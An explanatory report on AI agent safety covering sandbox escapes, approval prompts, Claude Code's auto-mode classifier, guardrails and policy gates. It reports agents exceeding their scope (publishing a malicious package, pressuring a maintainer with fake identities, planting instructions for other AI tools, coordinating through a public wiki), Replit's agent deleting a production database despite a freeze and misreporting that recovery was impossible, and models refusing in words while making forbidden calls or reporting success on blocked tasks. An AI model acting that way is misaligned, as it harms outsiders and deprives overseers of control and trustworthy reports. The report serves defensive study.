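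OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible but did not comment on details such as these, according to wallstreet-online's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*, a German news agency report. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that a researcher described the episode as a hacking attempt, a description OpenAI disputed. Either way, the filter failed to enforce OpenAI's intended distinction between reading and writing.

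The wiki also let agents communicate with each other. Running each agent on a separate machine stops it from reading another agent's files, but two agents can still communicate if both can write to the same public page. This matters when an operator treats the agents' work as independent, for example by checking whether their answers agree. DSEwiki may not have been the only site involved. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding other sites, although they had not established where all the activity came from.

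The same kind of failure can occur in a commercial sandbox. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that the security company AIR had found that an approved server could pass data from Vercel Sandbox to an unapproved server. AIR's co-founder said that Vercel had asked for time to find a patch.

### Trusted software outside the sandbox acts on the agent's output

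A sandbox can confine an agent's actions and still let harmful output reach software with more permissions. For example, a coding agent that can write only to a project folder might put a damaging command in a build script there. If the developer later runs the script outside the sandbox, the command has access to everything in the developer's account, even though the agent never wrote outside the folder.

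The malicious package that Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's evaluation caused harm in a similar way. It was available for about an hour on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The open network had allowed Mythos 5 to publish the package, but the model had not targeted this company and had no information that it existed.

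The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered agents that tried to influence people and software outside their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately reduced the safeguards by giving the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools, and by switching off the developers' classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI found no attempt to break out of them.

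In 10 of the runs, however, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent files to real people and planted instructions where other AI coding tools might follow them. One left messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering other agents accounts and materials, which later agents used. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

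These attempts targeted people and programs that could do things the agents could not. The maintainer could approve a change to software that other people used, and a coding assistant might have access to its owner's files. A virtual machine can't stop the maintainer or the assistant from acting on a message they have received.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That means Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor way to compare the models, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

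Some prompts also contained errors that led an agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. These errors may have encouraged the behaviour but don't fully explain it, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the necessary instructions. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people, and it is unclear how far the agents recognised that the people were real.

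The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped the evaluation within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

AISI writes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. An unchanged sandbox can therefore become less effective, because a more capable model may find uses for an open connection that earlier models did not. AISI now plans to restrict network access on its simulated networks more precisely, as it already did in its other evaluations, and to require a reason each time it allows an agent onto the internet.

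### From test environments to deployed products

The rates from these evaluations are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent will attack someone, because Anthropic and AISI asked their models to break into computers and removed safeguards that normally accompany a released model. Anthropic states that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found, but its report describes no test of this. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

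The same causes can arise in commercial deployments. A company that buys an agent from one supplier and hosting from another can misunderstand who is responsible for blocking network access, as Anthropic and Irregular did. Its system prompt can also describe restrictions that nobody has put in place. A deployed agent may be less likely than a capture-the-flag agent to look for the resulting gap, but an attacker can prompt it to do so by planting instructions in a document.

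DSEwiki is closer to ordinary use in one respect, because the agents' task was to find information on the web, which is also what commercial research agents do for customers. These agents had permission to access the web, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). But the task gave them unusual reasons to cooperate. Some received questions that other agents had already answered, and the time limit became much shorter after the first round. A company whose agents work on unrelated tasks might never see them exchange answers, even if its filter has the same weakness.

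A failure in a deployed product could be more serious in other ways. Anthropic ran its evaluations on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. A working agent often needs its user's files, email or credentials, so a mistaken network setting can expose these as well as endanger outsiders. The failure may also take longer to discover. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing a very large number of transcripts, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. A small company may not keep such detailed records or have anyone to read them.

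Closing the network completely is also less practical in a product than in an evaluation. Many evaluations can run offline, but an agent that books travel or updates software has to contact outside services. Its operator can limit which services it reaches and give it credentials that permit only the necessary actions, but some harmful requests will resemble legitimate ones. AISI acknowledges that in several of its cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome. The open-source maintainer had time to examine a suspicious proposal and reason to distrust the stranger who sent it, whereas someone supervising a coding agent may have to judge dozens of requests in an afternoon, most of them harmless.

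## Do people stop dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

An approval prompt shows the user what the agent proposes to do and pauses the agent until the user answers. If the user refuses, the action does not run and the agent can try something else. This protects users only if they recognise a dangerous request, which depends on what the prompt shows and how closely they read it.

### What the user sees, and what disappears over time

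In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. A coding agent can show the old and new text together for a file edit, but for a shell command it usually shows a single line containing the command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that these single-line prompts are the most common kind in real products and give users the least information.

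A command often doesn't reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Other commands are dangerous only on some machines. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players judged such requests. One was to read a shell settings file, which is harmless unless the developer keeps passwords or access keys there.

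A user who is tired of answering prompts can tell the program not to ask again, or write an "always allow" rule. A rule that allows a code formatter to run adds little risk, but one that allows any Python command permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The user may have been thinking of one harmless script, but the rule also lets every later Python command run without a prompt.

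Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it describes as practically equivalent. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

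Users can also skip the prompts. In Claude Code's bypass mode, most actions run without a prompt, although rules that forbid an action still apply. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode, and 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Both choices lower the share of risky actions that reach the check, which is c in the earlier calculation.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

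In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The company's August article put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, because most requests are harmless and a careful user should approve them. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of them, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't establish that attention declined either, because the mix of users and requests may have changed between the two counts.

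Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people do read plans. But users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. A better test is to show people requests that researchers already know are dangerous.

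### The comparison with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this and published the results in its August article. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

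Each of the 1,053 testers saw one planted command, so 1,053 is also the number of decisions. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Adding these testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or by about half a percentage point.

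The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the human figure may not apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were supposed to be obvious. Anthropic calls the testers "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so their programming experience is uncertain. The article doesn't list the planted commands or give the number of harmless requests the testers refused. The classifier may also have had an easier task than usual, because it checks whether an action fits the user's request, and the planted commands probably fitted badly.

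People did much better in two other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of 34 people who did not work in software approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time. Players of scalex.dev's game missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays.

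Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. The game's players were looking for threats. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among routine ones without knowing it was coming, which is closer to what someone supervising a coding agent does.

Yan's participants also approved some unrequested actions far more often than others. Only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. In some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures, people may have welcomed the extra help.

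### Is fatigue the explanation?

According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, earlier research found that people pay less attention to warnings that keep recurring, an effect called habituation. Research on permission prompts also found that users don't necessarily understand the requests they see. Most of this research concerned settings outside software development.

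Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw at most one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Even so, fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from previous work, or may not have understood the commands. On these figures, people would still approve most dangerous commands if a tool only reminded them to take breaks.

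Another of Yan's results makes it doubtful that fewer prompts are enough. Before the simulated day, a second group of 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions (about 40%). When a prompt for overreach appeared, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

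Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan did not test this. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison was not fully random. Participants felt in control whichever system they used, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a system protected them.

Time pressure may also lead people to approve dangerous actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and that designers shouldn't read it as growing trust. A developer with a deadline may know that a command carries some risk and approve it anyway.

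Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Someone who watches the general direction of the work may notice a problem that no single approval prompt would reveal. But an interruption comes after the agent has started acting, so it does little to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

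### How auto mode replaces the prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the alternative as an optional preview in March 2026. In one example from the company's own incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent found branches on the shared server whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

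In auto mode, the program first compares such a command with the user's rules. A narrow rule that allows or forbids the command usually decides whether it runs. But the program sets aside broad rules when it enters auto mode, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip review. If no rule applies, the program allows read-only actions and most file edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including the command to delete the branches.

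The classifier is a language model that, as Anthropic described it in March, works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something it shouldn't. It also doesn't receive tool output, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. As a result, it lacks some context. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. A separate scanner examines tool output and warns the agent about suspicious content.

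In the example, the classifier should block the deletion, because a vague request to clean up doesn't authorise an irreversible change to shared work. The program returns the reason for the block to the agent, which can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier gives no usable verdict, the program refuses the action, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

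Anthropic has changed what happens when the classifier blocks an action and nobody is there to ask. In the March account, a non-interactive run would end after repeated blocks. The current documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. Continuing is convenient when the blocked action was harmless, but it also gives an agent more chances to find an unsafe action that the classifier will allow.

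On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Anthropic later made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed in a check dated 12 November. Non-interactive runs with no mode set start in Manual, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Most people who start an interactive session with default settings therefore now have a classifier reviewing their agent's commands.

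### How often the classifier is wrong

The published rates vary greatly with the actions tested.

| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority | Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in front of paid testers | Anthropic and a vendor, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
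| Artificial attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research with Anthropic, August 2026 | Not stated | 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 | 81% |

The first row is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

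The last row comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs or restart services. The wording was often vague, and targets the user had authorised sat next to similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unsafe actions.

Both c and d were low. Only 91 of the unsafe actions (64%) reached the classifier, which blocked 30% of those, so auto mode stopped 19% overall. The other 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier because developers can normally review and reverse them. In this test, though, some files in the folder represented the state of live systems. The agent edited those files because the usual command was unavailable, not to evade the check.

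Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the test to be difficult. Few projects keep the state of a production system in an editable file. They also tested an early version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information and more rules. Their result still shows that a miss rate holds only for the mix of actions tested. The classifier also blocked 32% of the safe actions it reviewed.

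Anthropic's two remaining arguments for auto mode are weaker than its controlled comparison. One uses sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and some return to manual approval for their riskiest work, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at preventing it.

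The other argument concerns prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even in bypass mode without additional safeguards. Because the models resisted almost all the attacks on their own, the test could show very little about what auto mode adds.

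Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise an ordinary-looking instruction to install a malicious package. Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got attacker-controlled code past auto mode in his own test setup, although the sample was small and the result is unconfirmed.

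### What a person can still add

A person may know things that aren't in the command or the conversation, such as that a colleague is using a server or that a customer is already angry. Someone also has to answer for the result. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that had adopted auto mode, and each made exceptions. One checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure because "you're still responsible for what happens". Another reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them, and the third configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so the exceptions are stronger evidence than the praise.

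The case for automated review is that boredom doesn't affect a classifier. In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier's performance stayed the same however long the session lasted. But a single mistake can affect many users, since an attacker who finds a request that gets past the classifier may be able to reuse it against everyone with the same settings.

Anthropic changed its advice less than its default. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the controlled comparison, which measured how people behave when prompts are frequent and mostly harmless, not how well they can judge a rare and important request.

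The evidence therefore favours automated review for routine commands and a human decision for the few actions that are irreversible or affect other people. Yan's results suggest that the approval prompt should describe the consequence in plain language, and *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes also showing whether the user could undo the action. No study here tested this combination on working developers, and it would fail if the classifier or the rules failed to send the right actions to a person.

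Users of auto mode can also set a limit in the conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier will then block deployments that it would otherwise allow. But it rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if the program removes that message to shorten a long history. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

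## Do instructions, refusals and content filters govern what an agent does?

People often use the word "guardrail" for instructions that a user types into the conversation to set a limit, for text filters, and for a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. These respond to different things, and none of them necessarily intercepts a tool call before it executes.

| Guardrail | What it observes | Can it prevent an action? |
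|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, because it is only text that the model reads | Only if the model follows it |
| Trained refusal | Everything in the prompt, including tool output | Yes, if the model makes no tool call, but refusing in words doesn't cancel a call |
| Text filter | The user's message, the model's reply, or both | It can stop a request before the model acts, but a filter on the reply can't undo a call that has already run |

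Some developers write an agent's limits in an instruction file. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, adds such a file to the prompt every time it calls the model, so the limits don't disappear when a conversation grows long. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) still classes them as soft constraints, because they depend entirely on how the model interprets them and a well-made prompt injection can override them.

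Ge also writes that two well-known filters, Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, screen harmful text but don't intercept tool calls. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, disagrees about NeMo Guardrails, which can apply rules to tool calls if a developer writes them. Yang objects that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete everything depends on the surrounding text, not on whether anyone can reverse the deletion. Ge and Yang are both promoting their own alternatives, but the objection is sound, because a polite request to erase a customer database contains nothing that a filter for harmful language would detect.

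### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had direct access to the live database throughout, and it deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,000 companies. SaaStr had not realized that the preview and live versions of the app shared a database.

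Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming Lemkin's report that the agent deleted production data while working in development, which Masad said "should never be possible". The agent's explanation, that it had panicked, is much weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of its motives whatever the real cause was.

Nothing in Replit blocked changes during the code freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products. According to Lemkin, the agent broke the new freeze within seconds of that post. The post appears in The Register's story, reproduced as AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025).

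The freeze that Lemkin relied on did nothing, and the agent also told him that he couldn't restore the database. He had given up on a rollback but tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Masad promised automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning mode. According to Replit's changelog for 1 August 2025, the agent gained access to the company's documentation, which might have prevented the false statement about recovery. Replit later added the planning mode, which Tessl describes as giving the agent a read-only relationship with the code. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze, and a user who leaves planning mode for a small job is again relying on instructions.

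The separation of databases matters most. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the development database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app, and Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. The separation limits what the agent can do, so it should hold even when the agent ignores an instruction.

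The restriction didn't cover every arrangement at first. Some older copies of apps shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026. The restriction applies to the production database that Replit manages, but an app's owner may have connected a different one.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how often a model's words and actions diverge. In February 2026 they gave six models simulated jobs in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Each job came with four or five mock tools that returned invented data.

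Each job had seven improper requests. In most of them the user tried to manipulate the model, for example by posing as a senior official, inventing an emergency or telling it to play an "evil confidant". In one, the user simply asked for restricted data. Two more requests per job were for permitted data, as a control. Every request had two versions, one that named the tools and one that gave only the goal.

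The researchers also varied the standing instructions. A neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help. A safety version also told it to verify authorisation before calling any tool and to explain any refusal, and a third version encouraged it to call tools proactively. After removing duplicates and errors, they had 13,533 runs with improper requests and 3,887 control runs.

A program checked every tool call against fixed rules. A run was safe in action if the model attempted no forbidden call, and safe in words if the final reply matched a refusal pattern, such as "I cannot", and contained none of the personal data planted in the tools. A run that was safe in words but not in action counted as a "GAP" case.

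| Model | No forbidden call attempted: neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Instructions affect what an agent does. Three sentences about authorisation more than doubled GPT-5.2's safe share, and a few sentences encouraging tool use halved it. A company that edits its prompt to make an agent more helpful could therefore undo much of the agent's protection without changing any safety setting. DeepSeek was the exception, because it made fewer tool calls of every kind when encouraged to use tools.

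Claude's high score comes largely from runs in which it called no tool, 74% of them under neutral instructions. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. The researchers conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance rather than better judgement. That seems too harsh, because calling no tool is a proper response to an improper request, and excluding those runs discards most of the successes.

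The paper reports that, under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave a safe final reply (a refusal) in 266 runs but had also attempted at least one forbidden call in 211 of them. Those 211 runs were 79.3% of its refusals and 28% of all its runs under those instructions (about 756). The share of refusals that included a forbidden call was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With safety instructions, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

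Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because the final reply came after the tool calls. A model might have opened a record, identified it as confidential and then declined to share it, although in a real system it would still have opened the record.

The figure also pools runs with and without enforcement. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so, which might lead the model to end by writing that it cannot help. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusing a request because it is harmful from reporting that the means are missing. A pattern that looks for "I cannot" may count both. The rates in *Mind the GAP* imply roughly 1,000 GAP cases, of which 511 came from the two thirds of runs without blocking. The third with blocking therefore produced about half of the cases, which suggests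 that blocking inflated the count, although it cannot explain the other 511.

GPT-5.2 also replaced private details with "[REDACTED]" in some replies while its tool calls contained the real values. A filter applied only to the replies would not have detected those values.

### What the enforcement result can show

Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with no runtime checks to runs in which software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool output. Under neutral instructions, enforcement lowered the share of runs that leaked planted data into the reply by 6 (Claude) to 31 (GLM) percentage points. The share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call didn't detectably change for any model.

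The second result does not rule out a small deterrent effect. Each group had about 252 runs per model, which gave a minimum detectable effect (the smallest true difference the test would detect 80% of the time) of 10 to 13 percentage points. If enforcement had cut attempts from 70% to 65%, the experiment would probably have missed it. The researchers therefore say only that they detected no deterrent. The minimum detectable effect may be even larger, because the runs included three repetitions of each set-up and were not fully independent.

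A larger sample wouldn't have helped much. The models learned of the enforcement only when the software denied a call. By then the run already counted as unsafe because it contained a forbidden attempt, so enforcement could hardly lower the measure. Counting further attempts after the first denial would be a better test. Cartagena and Teixeira leave that to future work, but they observed informally that some models stopped after a denial while others retried through different tools. A few reported success on tasks that the software had blocked.

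### Later tests of the same gap

Two studies from October 2026 found a similar gap, but they tested no models from 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models have narrowed it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, sent each harmful request to five open-weight models in three versions: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools available and wording that pressed the model to comply. With tools available but no added pressure, the models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they refused in plain chat. The refusals and tool calls came from separate conversations, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira compared words and actions within one conversation. Unlike the plain chat requests, those with tools available explicitly invoked particular tools, which may account for part of the gap.

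Safety instructions again helped some models more than others, lowering the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring this activity to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool. Refusing in chat and declining to act therefore seem to share only part of a mechanism.

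*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small open-weight models a web address and a harmful task that the page would help with. In 33.6% of the calls that fetched the page, the model also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page changes nothing by itself, so this is a milder failure than exporting patient records. Three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) distinguished harmful requests from requests merely to summarise the page, but not reliably. They fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests and 93% to 99% of the summary requests.

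### What safeguards in the model add

A rule outside the model can block only what somebody thought to forbid, whereas a model can assess the purpose of a request that nobody foresaw. Some harm also involves no action that a rule could catch. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but for another 59.5% it gave a harmful answer from its training, without making a tool call that a check could have blocked.

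Model-level safeguards also reduce the number of attempts that other protections must stop. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of runs under neutral instructions and 27% under safety instructions. If an external check missed one forbidden attempt in ten in both cases, attempts would get through in 6.9% of runs under neutral instructions and 2.7% under safety instructions.

Training can have a similar effect. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, and this also reduced harmful tool calls in the three cases where the model still used tools normally. Some harmful calls remained, and the researchers ran each training recipe only once. Yang therefore presents an external check as a complement to such training, to catch mistakes the trained model still makes.

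But a model may also act less carefully on the assumption that such a check exists. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude noted in its reasoning that the user was trying to manipulate it and that it would not help bypass security. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production secrets, including a database password. Enforcement was on in that run and blocked the requests. The runs without enforcement had no access controls, so the same calls would have succeeded.

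## What can a check on every action guarantee?

A policy gate runs outside the model and allows or blocks each tool call, so an attacker who persuades the model that a payment is urgent must still get the payment past the gate. The gate can therefore offer a firmer guarantee than an instruction or a text filter, but only for the calls that reach it and the harms that its rules describe.

### How a gate decides

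*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a gate called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do, including its permitted types of action and spending limits. Suppose an agent with a limit of $5,000 per transaction asks to refund a customer $6,000.

1. The program that runs the agent intercepts the call and waits for a decision.
2. The gate identifies the agent from its passport and verifies the signature. It refuses the call if the passport has expired or doesn't cover refunds.
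3. The gate looks up the rules for refunds and refuses if it finds none.
4. It checks that the request states an amount, a currency and a reason in the expected form, so that the rules can compare like with like.
5. It applies each rule. Because $6,000 is over the limit, it refuses and tells the agent why.
6. If no rule had objected, the gate would have allowed the refund or, where the passport requires approval, passed it to a person.
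7. It signs and stores a record of the decision.

Gates for other tools may need to do more at the fourth step. A gate that protects a folder, for example, has to convert every file path to a standard form, or the agent could reach the same folder under another name.

The passport describes the agent, not its current task, so a $400 refund with an acceptable reason would pass even if nobody had asked for one. The check adds a small delay, with a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, excluding the time to reach the server.

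### A bank agent that could not pay anyone

Uchibeke's company tested the gate in a public contest where participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the gate had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions.

At the easiest level, the policy set high limits and accepted any recipient. In 202 of the 788 attempts, the model never requested a transfer. The other 586 reached the gate, which allowed 581. Participants succeeded 588 times (74.6%), including seven times before the company had fully connected the gate. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

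The paper describes the policy at the hardest level as "zero capabilities, $0 limit". A gate with that policy would also refuse an honest customer's payment, and the contest didn't measure legitimate payments. Elsewhere the paper says the policy permitted transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of zero. The result shows that no participant talked their way past the gate, but not that the gate can distinguish a fraudulent transfer from a legitimate one, which is much harder. Participants also chose their own level, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate.

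### Two permitted calls with a forbidden result

The Open Agent Passport judges each call separately. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case where this isn't enough. An employee asks an agent to read a confidential quarterly report and later to email an outside partner a summary that draws on the report.

| Call | Judged alone | Judged with the session's history |
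|---|---|---|
| Read the quarterly report | Allowed, because the employee may see it | Allowed, and the gate records that the agent has read confidential material |
| Email a summary to the partner | Allowed, because the partner is an approved contact | Blocked, because the summary may reveal confidential figures |

Payments can combine in the same way. Three $4,000 transfers are each within a $5,000 limit but together move $12,000. A running total is enough to catch this, and Uchibeke plans to add one. The email is harder to catch because the gate has to track where the information in it came from.

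*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that keeps such a record, known as data provenance. Before each call, PACE freezes the arguments so they can't change after the check. It compares them with values the agent has already received and links the matches in a graph, which runs from documents, web pages and tool results to the proposed action. Operators label sources that contain secrets and sources that an attacker could have written. If a path leads from a labeled source to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for a link to cut, which in practice usually means blocking the call.

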